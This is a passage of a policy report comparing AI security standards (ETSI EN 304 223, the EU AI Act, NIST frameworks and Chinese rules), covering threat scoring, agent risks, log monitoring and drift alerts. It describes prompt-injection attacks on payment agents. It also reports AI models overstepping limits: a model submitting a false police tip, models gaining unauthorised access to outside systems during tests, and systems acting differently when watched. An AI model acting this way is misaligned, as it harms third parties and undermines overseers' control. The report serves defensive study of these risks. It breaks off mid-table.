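Huang and colleagues then remove judgement from the later steps by using fixed rules to turn the control scores into a rating of how feasible each attack in ATLAS is. The same scores always give the same result, but people still have to score the controls and decide which ones count against which attack. When the researchers simulated stronger controls on five open-source AI projects, the overall scores improved (from 324 to 266 for one project), but the worst single risk did not change because its key controls were still missing. The framework does not estimate how often attacks happen, so it could not settle the disagreement between the two operators.

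Agreement was higher in *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents that make payments. The researchers scored threats with the Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) and asked eight experts to place threats in its severity bands. The experts matched the reference band in 111 of 120 ratings (92.5%). This shows that a common scoring system can bring experts to the same answer, but not that the answer is right, because the reference bands came from the researchers' own scoring and not from actual losses.

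*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports far less agreement among three experts in a neighbouring field, who rated AI responses about mental health. Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means agreement no better than chance, was −0.014 for likelihood and −0.001 for severity. The experts disagreed systematically because they held different views about what an AI system should do in such conversations, so clearer instructions alone might not have helped. Mental health is very different from card fraud, and three people are a very small sample, but ETSI asks firms in its guide to document the same two things, likelihood and severity, for each threat.

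The size of a loss may be even harder to agree on than its probability. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), experts estimated how much AI would help criminals carry out a ransomware attack. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the impact, varied much more than their estimates of probabilities. In the bank's calculation, that would make the £2 million at least as doubtful as the 6.25%.

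Even the severity scale can have gaps. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk, defined a "severe" financial loss as $100 million to $10 billion and a "catastrophic" one as $100 billion or more. An expert who expected a loss of $50 billion had no matching category.

Expertise also seems to help earlier, in finding threats. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (2024) describes a small trial of a guided tool in which four participants found every relevant threat, a result the researchers linked to knowledge of AI. They still wanted security experts or additional tools to take the analysis further. None of these studies tested ratings made under EN 304 223.

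### Risk to the firm and risk to other people

The break-even calculation counts only the operator's losses. Suppose the same poisoning also cost customers £3 million that the bank did not repay. Counting their losses would lower the break-even chance from 6.25% to 2.5%. A bank that put the chance at 4% and counted only its own losses would reject the control, even though it was worth buying for the bank and its customers together, and the bank could still conform to EN 304 223.

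CEN and CENELEC wrote *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft European standard numbered prEN 18228, to support the EU's AI Act. It went out for comment in May 2026. The draft covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and, according to its scope clause, is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". Damage to property counts when it can affect people's health, safety or rights.

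This difference changes which events count as serious. If a poisoned model let through £2 million of fraud and the bank absorbed the whole loss, the event would be serious under the bank's security assessment but might count for little under the draft. If the model instead blocked honest customers in one district for a weekend, the bank might lose little money, but some customers could not buy medicine. The draft would focus on the harm to those customers, whether an attack or a retraining mistake caused it. Attacks still matter under the draft because providers have to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which can be intentional.

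The older international guidelines are closer to EN 304 223. ISO 31000, the general guideline on risk management, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on the objectives of the organisation using it, so a risk can also be an opportunity. ISO/IEC 23894 applies the same approach to AI. It recommends that organisations consider consequences for individuals and society as well as for the business, so a careful user might list much the same harms as under the draft. But the organisation still sets its own criteria for weighing those harms against its other aims.

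The draft follows product-safety practice instead. For example, it takes its definition of a risk management file from a standard for medical devices. It treats risk as the probability and severity of harm, and it requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, reduce the risks, and evaluate the remaining risks individually and together. But CEN-CENELEC did not specify acceptable levels, so two providers could still set different limits. They would have the same trouble estimating probabilities, but neither could justify its limit simply by pointing to its own low losses.

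### What AI agents add

An AI agent repeatedly prompts a model, uses tools to act on the model's output, and feeds the results back into the next prompt. The bank's complaints assistant becomes an agent once it can look up an account, release a payment and check whether the release worked.

EN 304 223 has no provision specifically about agents, although its rule on giving a system only the permissions it needs applies to them. ETSI's guide also recommends listing every integration and permission, asking a security specialist what harm they could do, and examining what would happen if the agent used its tools in the wrong order. Order matters because actions that are harmless separately can be dangerous in a particular sequence. For example, an assistant might be allowed to change a customer's phone number and to release a payment after sending a code to that number. An attacker who gets it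 to change the number to their own and then start a payment will receive the code. With ten tools there are 90 ordered pairs of different tools and 720 sequences of three, so a threat model that considers each tool separately will miss most of the combinations.

Aviv and colleagues did a fuller analysis of version 0.2 of the Agent Payments Protocol, which Google released in April 2026 so that shopping agents can pay on a user's behalf, including when the user is away. The protocol relies on signed "mandates" that record what the user has authorised. The researchers divided a transaction into five phases, described five ways of arranging the agents and tools, and found 48 threats, eight of which were rated High in at least one arrangement.

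Many of these threats do not require the attacker to forge a signature. Product listings, messages from other agents and results from tools shape a purchase before anyone signs for it, and the mandates do not protect them. A seller could plant instructions in a product description that lead the agent to choose the wrong item, and the agent would then produce a valid mandate for it. No public deployment was available to test, so Aviv and colleagues built their own and demonstrated attacks covering all eight High threats. This took only five demonstrations because a single attack can chain several threats.

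Vassilev and colleagues note that current defences against prompt injection do not stop every technique, and suggest that designers assume such attacks are possible wherever a model reads untrusted material. One option is to split the work between models with different permissions. In the bank's case, one model could read complaints but not move money. It would pass only an account number and a request type to a second model, which could release payments.

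Agents also make the provision on configuration changes harder to meet. In the payment study, the threats that applied depended on how the agents and tools were connected, so adding one shared tool could make an earlier assessment out of date. Aviv and colleagues built a scanner that identifies which threats apply to a particular deployment and runs the matching checks, which could make frequent reassessment much easier. So far they have evaluated it only on their own test system.

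## Turning "monitor the system's behaviour" into logs, thresholds and alerts

A threat model lists the attacks a firm expects. To find out whether one is happening, the firm has to watch the system while it runs, which Principle 12 of EN 304 223, "Monitor the system's behaviour", covers. The principle requires only logging, and its other provisions are recommendations. A firm with a strong reason for not following them could therefore conform without reading its logs.

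### What the four provisions cover

Provision 5.4.2-1 requires operators to keep a record of what the system and its users do, so they can check compliance with security rules, investigate incidents and fix vulnerabilities. An assessor can test the log against these purposes. For example, the bank's log doesn't support an investigation if it can't show which customer's message led the complaints assistant to release a payment.

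The other three provisions are recommendations:

- **5.4.2-2:** Operators analyse their logs to check that the model still produces the desired outputs, and to detect anomalies and breaches.
- **5.4.2-3:** Operators and developers monitor internal states, meaning what happens inside a model between its input and its output.
- **5.4.2-4:** Operators and developers track performance over time to detect sudden or gradual changes that could affect security.

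ETSI recommends monitoring internal states only where this could help a firm address threats or carry out future analysis. The earlier Technical Specification recommended it where firms "feel" it could help, so the final wording makes a firm's decision slightly easier for an assessor to challenge.

Records of a system's configuration help explain what monitoring finds. Developers "shall" keep an audit trail of models, datasets and prompts, and "should" log changes to system prompts, the standing instructions given to a language model. Suppose the bank's assistant starts refusing far more requests on a Tuesday. If the log shows an employee rewrote its instructions on Monday, the bank has an innocent explanation to check first.

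### Four systems, and "no action taken"

ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the implementation guide for the standard, gives examples of each provision for four imaginary systems: a chatbot that runs on another company's model, a fraud detector, a large-model platform that sells access to customers, and an open model from a small organisation.

| | Chatbot | Fraud model | Large-model platform | Open model |
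|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | Times, session IDs and response times, kept for one year | Access attempts, predictions and flagged transactions, kept for "X years" | Fine-tuning, deployments and usage metadata, kept for "a defined period" | Contributor IDs, training rounds and flagged data, kept for six months |
| Log analysis | Alert when failed queries pass a threshold | Alert when the model flags unusually many transactions in a short period | Alert on sudden spikes in sensitive requests or attempts to break the model's safety rules | Users and operators report odd behaviour by email |
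| Internal states | No action taken | Track the importance of features such as location | Possibly inspect weights in critical uses | Track which parts of a text the model attends to |
| Performance over time | No action taken | Test for shifts in transactions | Track changes in language, emojis and jargon | No action taken |

ETSI left the "X" as a placeholder because the period depends on financial regulations. The guide gives no numerical threshold for any of the alerts, and its examples are optional. Sotiropoulos, whose UK guide was meant to be the basis for ETSI's, notes that firms can meet the provisions with other solutions.

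"No action taken" is reasonable for the chatbot's internal states, since another company operates the model and the chatbot's owner probably can't see inside it. ETSI gives a weaker reason for not tracking the chatbot's performance, which is that the owner does not use customers' prompts for training. But a chatbot can get worse without retraining, for example when customers start asking about a new product or the supplier replaces the underlying model.

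The guide is also inconsistent on this point. Under the provision on internal states, ETSI suggests that the same firm track how many conversations need a human, because a rise can reveal gradual degradation. This is a way of monitoring performance over time, and a firm that read only the entry for 5.4.2-4 would miss it.

For the open model, ETSI's reasons are that it is not continuously trained and that it is new. The second reason will stop applying as the model ages, but ETSI does not suggest when to reconsider.

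The fraud example also has a gap. Its suggested alert goes off when the model flags too many transactions, which would catch a fault that blocks honest customers. But successful poisoning or evasion is likely to make the model flag too few, so a bank that adopts the example should set a lower limit as well as an upper one.

### What a checkable monitoring rule contains

A monitoring rule is checkable when someone who did not write it can tell whether the firm followed it. Writing such a rule requires several decisions, and EN 304 223 settles few of them. The right-hand column below shows what the bank might choose.

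| Decision | What EN 304 223 provides | The bank's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Events to log | "System and user actions" | Every score, blocked payment and tool call |
| Retention | Developers "should" document a retention time | 13 months |
| Metric | None | Shift in where payments are made |
| Baseline | None | Last year's payments |
| Threshold | None | An index above 0.20 |
| Frequency of review | Developers "should" suggest one | Weekly |
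| Who responds | Operators and developers "shall" have an incident management plan | The fraud analyst on call |
| How fast | None | Within four hours |

The bank can now write a usable rule. Every Monday, the fraud team compares the past week's payments with last year's. If the index is above 0.20, the analyst on call starts investigating within four hours, and the bank suspends its monthly retraining until the analyst has explained the shift. The suspension matters because poisoned payments harm the model when it trains on them.

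An assessor could recalculate the index from the logs and compare the time of each alert with the time of the analyst's first note. With continuous auditing, in which evidence reaches the assessor automatically, the assessor could do this throughout the year. These checks would show whether the bank follows its rule, but not whether 0.20 is a sensible threshold.

ETSI can be more specific when it writes about familiar technology. A working draft of EN 304 621, its planned standard for network management systems, requires logs to be stored outside the environment in which the system runs and inconsistent clocks to be reported as a security event. The draft also pairs monitoring requirements with tests and varies the obligations by type of equipment, such as home devices or mobile base stations. Engineers have measured delays and error rates in networks for decades, but they have much less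 experience of measuring whether a language model is behaving suspiciously.

The US also lacks agreed methods. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report, draws on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 250 participants in total. Participants said it was often unclear what to monitor, how far a measurement should move before somebody acts, and what to do after an anomaly. So if ETSI's standard had set a number, it might have been easy to check but hard to justify.

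UK Government guidance for departments sensibly suggests that an organisation first set logging objectives that fit the threats it faces, and then choose the types of log and the storage. The bank's threat model already contains most of what it needs to set those objectives. For instance, if an attacker could extract the model by making slow test payments across many cards, the bank has to log payment attempts so that it can link the cards.

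### Deciding when data has drifted

The most direct measure of the bank's fraud model is how much fraud it catches, and ETSI suggests tracking the accuracy of a model's predictions. But the bank may not learn that a payment was fraudulent until the customer disputes it weeks later. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that correct answers are often delayed, costly or unavailable once a system is in use. The bank can see changes in the incoming payments immediately, so it makes sense to monitor those changes too.

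ETSI recommends statistical tests for shifts in transactions but doesn't name one. A common measure in credit scoring is the population stability index (PSI). An analyst sorts the data into groups and compares each group's old and new shares:

PSI = sum over all groups of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Here "ln" is the natural logarithm. If the shares have not changed, the index is zero. Any change makes it positive, because the two factors for each group always have the same sign. In an invented example, the bank sorts payments into three groups by location:

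| Location of payment | Old share | New share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's home region | 80% | 60% | −0.20 × ln(0.60 ÷ 0.80) = 0.0575 |
| Elsewhere in the country | 15% | 25% | 0.10 × ln(0.25 ÷ 0.15) = 0.0511 |
| Abroad | 5% | 15% | 0.10 × ln(0.15 ÷ 0.05) = 0.1099 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.2185 |

The index is about 0.22, which would trigger an alert set at 0.20 but not one set at 0.25. As a rule of thumb, analysts often treat values below 0.10 as a small change and values above 0.25 as a large one. Two banks with identical payments could choose different thresholds and both conform to EN 304 223. A bank that didn't calculate the index could also conform if it had a strong enough reason.

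Whether an alert fires also depends on how the bank groups its payments. Payments abroad account for half of the index because their share tripled. If the bank had put all payments outside the home region in one group, the shares would have moved from 80% and 20% to 60% and 40%. The index would then be 0.196, and even the alert at 0.20 would not fire.

The index also depends on the baseline. Suppose customers' habits change in four equal monthly steps from the old shares to the new ones. A bank that compares each month with the previous month would never see an index above 0.02, while a bank that compares each month with the original shares would see 0.22 by the fourth month. Since provision 5.4.2-4 covers gradual as well as sudden changes, a bank that follows it needs a baseline that stays fixed for a reasonable time.

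An alert of this kind shows only that payments no longer look like those in the baseline, not why. Payments abroad may triple because of summer holidays, a new account for exchange students or a gang with stolen cards. The model may also handle the new pattern well, so the analyst has reason to investigate before deciding whether to change it.

### How many alerts are real

Alerts about individual requests raise a different difficulty, because attacks are usually rare. Suppose a large-model platform receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 100 are attacks. Its detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest requests. These figures are also invented, and they sound good for the detector. On an average day:

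- real alerts = 100 × 0.95 = 95
- false alarms = 999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- share of alerts that are real = 95 ÷ 1,095 ≈ 8.7%

Roughly 11 out of every 12 alerts are false. If each alert takes five minutes to review, the platform's alerts take about 91 hours of work a day, which would require more than 11 analysts on eight-hour shifts. After a few weeks, analysts may well start to close alerts without reading them properly.

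Catching more attacks would hardly help:

| Detector | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 100% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 100 | 1,000 | 9.1% |
| 80% detection, 0.01% false alarms | 80 | 100 | 44% |

The stricter detector in the last row reduces the work to 15 hours a day, which two people could do, but it misses 20 attacks a day instead of five. That might be acceptable if the model can only draft emails, but much less so if it can move money. If a firm reports only its detection rate, readers can't tell whether its staff can keep up with the alerts.

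Firms can automate the first response. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors the company's models during tests for attempts to probe aggressively or escape a test environment, and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. This settles in advance who responds and how fast, two of the decisions that ETSI leaves to firms. But automatic blocking makes false alarms more disruptive. On the invented platform, it would stop about 1,000 honest requests every day.

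Rao and colleagues list how to balance automated and human checks as an open question. They also cite a concern that humans may not keep up with the speed and complexity of live monitoring. The platform's figures suggest that this can happen even when a detector correctly classifies 99.9% of honest requests.

### A false police tip and the delay in finding it

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's task was to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and it had never reached investigators.

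The tip was in the police's spam all along, but they had little reason to look there. Anthropic probably had a record of it too, since it could later give the date, the model and the task. Neither record led anyone to raise the matter for most of those 81 days.

Fortune gives no cause for the delay. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) relays a TechCrunch report that Anthropic discovered the tip only after more than two months. If that is right, late discovery accounts for most of the delay and slow notification for the rest. That still doesn't explain why nobody at Anthropic noticed sooner. The company may not have reviewed the relevant log, or may have reviewed it while looking for something else, and the two faults would need different remedies.

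Another late discovery at the same company is easier to explain, because the first search did not cover the relevant transcript. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models did. The scan missed some transcripts of tests that also had internet access. Staff came across these in August while preparing material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found the fourth case about seven months after it was recorded in January.

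Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four cases and no others of similar or worse severity. Only software can feasibly review this many transcripts, and the result depends on what the software searches for. A search for serious break-ins could miss a false entry in a web form, which Anthropic regards as much less severe.

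Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of unintended behaviour, including the submission of sensitive forms on real websites, and reports minimal real-world impact from the cases found so far. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This reduces the chance of another false tip but does not speed up log review.

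EN 304 223's logging requirement would have done little to shorten the delay. The analysis that might have revealed the tip falls under provision 5.4.2-2, which is only a recommendation and gives no timeframe. A firm that wanted to avoid such a delay would have to set its own deadline, such as one working day to review each form that a model submits to an outside website.

### Logs and personal data

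The most useful log for an investigator is often the most intrusive one for customers. If a complaint to the bank contains a hidden instruction, an investigator needs the text of the complaint to find it, but that text may mention a customer's illness, debts or divorce. EU and UK data protection law requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and keep it no longer than necessary.

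ETSI's guide mostly resolves the conflict in favour of collecting less. The chatbot's owner should log details such as times and session IDs, but avoid logging full prompts and replies unless it anonymises them or explicitly needs them for troubleshooting. ETSI also recommends encrypting logs, restricting access to them and periodically reviewing how long to keep them. The standard itself requires operators to tell end-users where and how the system will use, access and store their data, so the bank can't start keeping customers' conversations without telling them.

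This is sensible for ordinary use, but an investigator who has only a log of times and session IDs can tell that a suspicious payment followed a particular conversation without being able to see what the customer wrote. The exception for troubleshooting may come too late, because a firm usually learns that it needs the text only after the conversation has ended.

As a compromise, a firm could keep full text for 30 days and then delete it unless an alert has marked the conversation for investigation. This works well if the firm notices attacks quickly. With a delay of 81 days, as in the Philadelphia case, the text would be gone before anyone looked for it. Faster review therefore helps privacy as well as security, because a firm that finds problems within a week has less need to keep everyone's messages for a year.

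Some privacy risk remains even without the text. Rao and colleagues cite research in which timestamps and details of an AI agent's activities could help outsiders identify its user. They also describe a trade-off between privacy and detail in tools that summarise many conversations at once. Such a summary might show the bank that complaints about blocked payments doubled last week, but not which message contained the hidden instruction.

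### Monitoring under the AI Act, ISO/IEC 24970 and NIST's report

The EU's AI Act imposes firmer duties, though mostly for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The provider must therefore design logging into the system, whereas ETSI's logging requirement falls on the operator. A bank that bought a high-risk system without adequate logging could point to the provider's failure to meet this requirement, which matters because a buyer often can't add detailed logs later.

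The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the provider and the deployer (the Act's term for an organisation that uses the system). This requirement is almost as general as "system and user actions". The Act lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance. For these systems, the log must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Providers and deployers must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

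ISO and IEC have been developing a standard for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, which could supply some of the missing detail. The draft describes common capabilities, requirements and an information model for recording events, and is designed for use with a risk management system. A shared format would help a bank combine logs from several suppliers, but the bank would still have to decide how large a shift should trigger an alert. European standards bodies have been working on the same text to support Article 12, and it may become a harmonised standard.

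Article 72 requires more analysis than ETSI's standard does. Providers of high-risk systems must follow a plan for monitoring them once they are on sale or in use, which the Act calls post-market monitoring. They must actively and systematically collect, document and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, and use it to evaluate whether the system still complies with the Act. A provider that stored its logs but never examined them would break this rule, although an operator doing the same might still conform to EN 304 223.

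| | EN 304 223 | AI Act, for high-risk systems | NIST's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | Operators "shall" log | Systems must record events automatically | Fragmented logs are a barrier |
| Retention | No period | At least six months, subject to other law | No period |
| Analysis | "Should" | Providers must analyse performance | The right frequency is an open question |
| Alert threshold | None | None | A gap |
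| Deadline for response | None | Deadlines for reporting serious incidents | Responsibility is an open question |

These duties may not apply to the bank's fraud model. The Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk but makes an exception for those that detect financial fraud. The bank might therefore be legally required to monitor the model that approves loans but only advised to monitor the one that blocks payments.

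In NIST's report, which contains no requirements, Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. This is broader than Principle 12, which covers changes in performance only where they could affect security. The only specific barrier they identify for security is detecting deceptive behaviour, since some AI systems seem to act differently when monitored. EN 304 223 has no provision on detecting such behaviour. Deceptive behaviour also matters for the bank's baseline, because a model's behaviour in testing may not predict its behaviour in use.

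The report also covers incentives, which neither ETSI's provisions nor a better metric would change. Workshop participants mentioned the cost of monitoring, the difficulty of hiring experts and the lack of reasons to report incidents. One asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Depending on the answer, a firm that pays for every hour of review may need one analyst or a team that works through the night.

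Article 73 of the AI Act generally requires providers of high-risk systems to report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, and sooner in some cases, including deaths. Because the deadline runs from awareness, a provider that discovers an incident months after it happened can still report it on time. Authorities would then have to rely on Article 72 to ask why the provider's monitoring had not found the incident earlier.

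## How the United States and China turn principles into security controls

NIST's report on monitoring contains no requirements, but NIST also maintains SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that most US federal agencies have to use. It has begun to adapt the catalogue to AI, so far only in draft. China has moved faster and set numerical requirements. Before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public, a company must test it with at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. Most of China's numerical requirements concern what the chatbot says, while the American controls mainly concern attacks on the system.

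### Four layers of American guidance

| Layer | What it contains | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), 2023 | Four functions: govern, map, measure, manage | Published; NIST is revising it |
| Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) 2.0, 2024 | 106 security outcomes | Published |
| Cyber AI Profile, NIST IR 8596 | The same 106 outcomes, ranked and annotated for AI | Preliminary draft, December 2025 |
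| AI overlays for SP 800-53 | Security controls adapted to particular uses of AI | Outline, January 2026 |

The AI RMF, the broadest layer, covers fairness and privacy as well as security. A bank applying it to a fraud-detection model would decide who is responsible for the model (govern), work out whom its mistakes could hurt (map), test and track its performance (measure), and deal with the worst problems first (manage). For security risks, the AI RMF refers readers to other NIST frameworks, including the CSF.

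The CSF covers an organisation's whole security programme under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. It lists 106 outcomes, such as monitoring networks to find possible attacks, without prescribing how to achieve them. A profile selects or ranks these outcomes for one setting. NIST has produced profiles for manufacturing, finance and telecommunications, among others.

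SP 800-53 is more concrete, listing more than a thousand controls and optional additions to them, called enhancements. An overlay adapts some of these controls to a particular use. NIST plans separate AI overlays for predictive models (such as fraud detectors), generative models, agents and AI developers.

### What the Cyber AI Profile covers and how it ranks outcomes

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) divides AI cybersecurity into three focus areas. "Secure" means protecting AI systems, along with their data and suppliers. "Defend" means using AI for security work, such as sorting through large numbers of alerts. "Thwart" means preparing for attackers who use AI, for example to imitate a manager's voice on the phone. EN 304 223 covers only the first area, so a bank that met every provision in it could still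 be unprepared for the fake phone call.

The draft ranks each outcome separately for each focus area. Priority 1 means high, 2 means moderate and 3 means "foundational", which Megas and colleagues say does not mean low. For example, managing the identities and credentials of users, services and hardware is priority 1 for Secure, because AI systems may need their own accounts and an organisation must be able to trace what they do. The same outcome is priority 2 for Defend and priority 1 for Thwart.

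Megas and colleagues call the ranking "a subjective exercise" based on observation and expert judgement. They offer no formula, and an organisation can change the priorities to suit its own risks. Some entries are hard to act on. Monitoring networks gets the top priority under Thwart, but the advice is mainly that "standard cybersecurity practices apply", so a security manager would learn little about what to do differently.

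People who commented on the draft asked for clearer definitions and an explanation of the method. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026) put forward four options in April:

- keep the three levels and define them better
- add a fourth level for activities to tackle first
- rate how far AI changes ordinary security practice
- drop the ranking altogether

The third option would rate measures by novelty instead of urgency. Many of the most urgent measures, such as controlling who can log in, would rate low because they are ordinary. On its sample page for this option, NIST rates the outcome on identities and credentials "minimal" for Secure, although the draft gives it the top priority. Dropping the ranking would avoid false precision, but it would leave a small firm with 318 entries (106 outcomes in each of three focus areas) and no suggestion of where to begin.

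### One monitoring outcome, from framework to control

Suppose a federal agency uses a model to spot false claims for benefits. The duty to monitor that model becomes more specific at each layer:

| Layer | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| AI RMF, Measure 2.4 | Monitor the system's functionality and behaviour in production |
| CSF 2.0, DE.CM-09 | Monitor hardware, software, runtime environments and their data for "potentially adverse events" |
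| Draft Profile | Priority 1 for Secure: track the actions AI takes, and possibly its inputs and outputs |
| SP 800-53, SI-04(02) | Use automated tools to support near real-time analysis of events |
| Draft overlay | Use those tools to look for poisoning, evasion and attempts to extract information about the model |

The Profile links DE.CM-09 to 12 controls in SP 800-53, including SI-04 on system monitoring, AU-12 on generating audit records and CA-07 on continuous monitoring. SI-04(02), an enhancement of SI-04, sets a much narrower requirement, which an agency that reads its logs only once a month does not meet.

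The agency would go through an assessment to show that it meets the control. NIST says the overlays can use its existing assessment guide, SP 800-53A, under which assessors examine documents, interview staff and run tests. The agency would have to produce the design and settings of its monitoring tools, make the responsible staff available, and let the assessor see the tools at work. An assessor might submit a harmless burst of near-identical claims and check whether anyone receives an alert. This would show that the tools run and that staff respond, but an attacker who submitted only a few poisoned claims a week could still go unnoticed.

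The overlay leaves the alert threshold to the agency. Its outline recommends alerting staff according to "organization-defined prioritizations and thresholds" (NIST, 2026). Unlike EN 304 223, SP 800-53 handles such gaps systematically. Many of its controls contain marked blanks, called organisation-defined parameters, which an agency has to fill in. If the agency writes that somebody will review every severe alert within an hour, an assessor can hold it to that deadline. The agency could write "a week" instead, but it would have to do so in a document that a senior official reads before accepting the system's risks.

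So far the overlay fills in very few of these blanks. The outline adds explanatory discussion to all 11 of its example controls, suggests a parameter for only one and rewords none. The suggested parameter is to scan for vulnerabilities when the system goes live, after significant changes to the model, and at further intervals that the organisation defines. The discussion of SI-04(02) covers poisoning, evasion and extraction, but its attack identifier is for model extraction only. NIST describes the examples as illustrative, so the finished overlay may be more specific.

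### Why the controls bind agencies but not firms

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 requires agencies to protect their information systems and to follow the mandatory standards that the Secretary of Commerce issues based on NIST's work. One of these, FIPS 199, sets out how to rate a system as low, moderate or high impact by the harm that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would cause. Another, FIPS 200, requires agencies to use the controls in SP 800-53. Each rating has a baseline set of these controls, which the agency can tailor. National security systems follow separate rules.

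No such law applies to companies in general, although contracts and some state laws give NIST's frameworks force in particular cases. NIST says organisations may use "as many – or as few" of the overlays' suggestions as they like. A bank could adopt the control on least privilege, ignore the one on monitoring, and truthfully say it had used NIST's AI overlay.

The baselines bind agencies more firmly than the overlays will. The outline assumes that an AI system is rated moderate and already has the moderate baseline in place. Five of the outline's 11 examples belong to that baseline, including SI-04(02), so an agency with such a system needs them whether or not NIST finishes the overlay. The other six are outside the baseline. They include threat modelling by developers and preventing the theft of information about a model, two of the measures most relevant to AI. Adding these six would probably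 be optional for an agency unless the White House budget office, which oversees agencies' security, required them.

The same division affects the agency's suppliers. An agency that buys its model from a company still has to show that the system meets the baseline, so it has good reason to demand evidence from the seller.

### What workshop participants wanted

NIST discussed the draft Profile at a workshop in January 2026. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026), published in August as NIST IR 8607, lists governance, consistent terms, use cases and the Profile's stability over time among the main themes. NIST says more than 6,500 people had joined the project's community by the time the draft came out, and the workshop and consultation together produced over 1,400 comments.

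Participants wanted the Profile to avoid guidelines that are too specific, because the technology changes quickly. They also asked for use cases, more examples of AI agents, and resources detailed enough to help smaller organisations apply the advice. NIST reports that participants also had trouble testing AI systems, and discussed performance metrics, benchmarks and certification as possible help. Respondents to the UK's consultation were similarly divided over how much detail to include. NIST's layered approach is a reasonable solution, but it only works once the overlays exist. The Profile can then stay general while the overlays, which are easier to replace one at a time, provide the specifics.

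Industry groups had related complaints. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity Coalition Hacking Policy Council Comment on NIST Cyber AI Profile* summarises comments from two of its initiatives. The Cybersecurity Coalition asked NIST to explain how its various frameworks work together, a fair request since a firm may have to consult four of them on a single issue such as logging. It also wanted more on how to identify AI agents and control their access, particularly when agents interact without human involvement. The Hacking Policy Council asked NIST to separate security risks from wider problems such as bias and hallucination (confident but false output), because organisations find, fix and disclose them in different ways.

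NIST has also treated agents as a separate project. In February 2026 it launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on agents' security and identity. It had already asked the public how to secure agents. The initiative may eventually resolve the Coalition's questions, but it began by organising work on standards and did not itself add controls to SP 800-53.

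### Delays and a new name

The Profile and the overlays are both unfinished. NIST planned to publish an initial public draft of the Profile, the second of at least three versions, in 2026. It held three more working sessions in April and May, and the project page still lists the status as "Reviewing Comments".

The overlays are further behind. NIST originally planned to publish a draft of the first overlay early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January it moved the target to the third quarter, which ended in June. Its project page, last updated on 20 October 2026, still lists the January outline as the newest draft. NIST intends to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

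On 29 September 2026, President Trump issued an executive order telling federal departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The page for the Profile is now called NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, and the overlays are now called NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (2026). NIST has not changed its earlier publications, so the "Cyber SI Profile" page links to a draft of the "Cyber AI Profile".

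The change of name from "AI" to "superintelligence" (SI) does not alter any control. Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that existing legal definitions also stay the same for now. The new name could still confuse people, since "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, while NIST's "Predictive SI" includes software that predicts when a machine will need repair. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies still write "AI", so a firm searching for federal guidance may need to try both terms.

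### How China attached numbers to broad duties

In July 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, and six other government bodies issued interim measures on generative AI. The measures took effect that August and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must use lawful training data and take effective steps to improve its quality. Content must uphold "core socialist values", and the measures forbid content such as incitement to overthrow the state. Providers whose services could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the regulator.

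These duties left a provider to guess how clean its data had to be and how often its model could slip. China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, supplied figures in a technical document, TC260-003, in February 2024:

| Subject | Minimum work | Result required |
|---|---|---|
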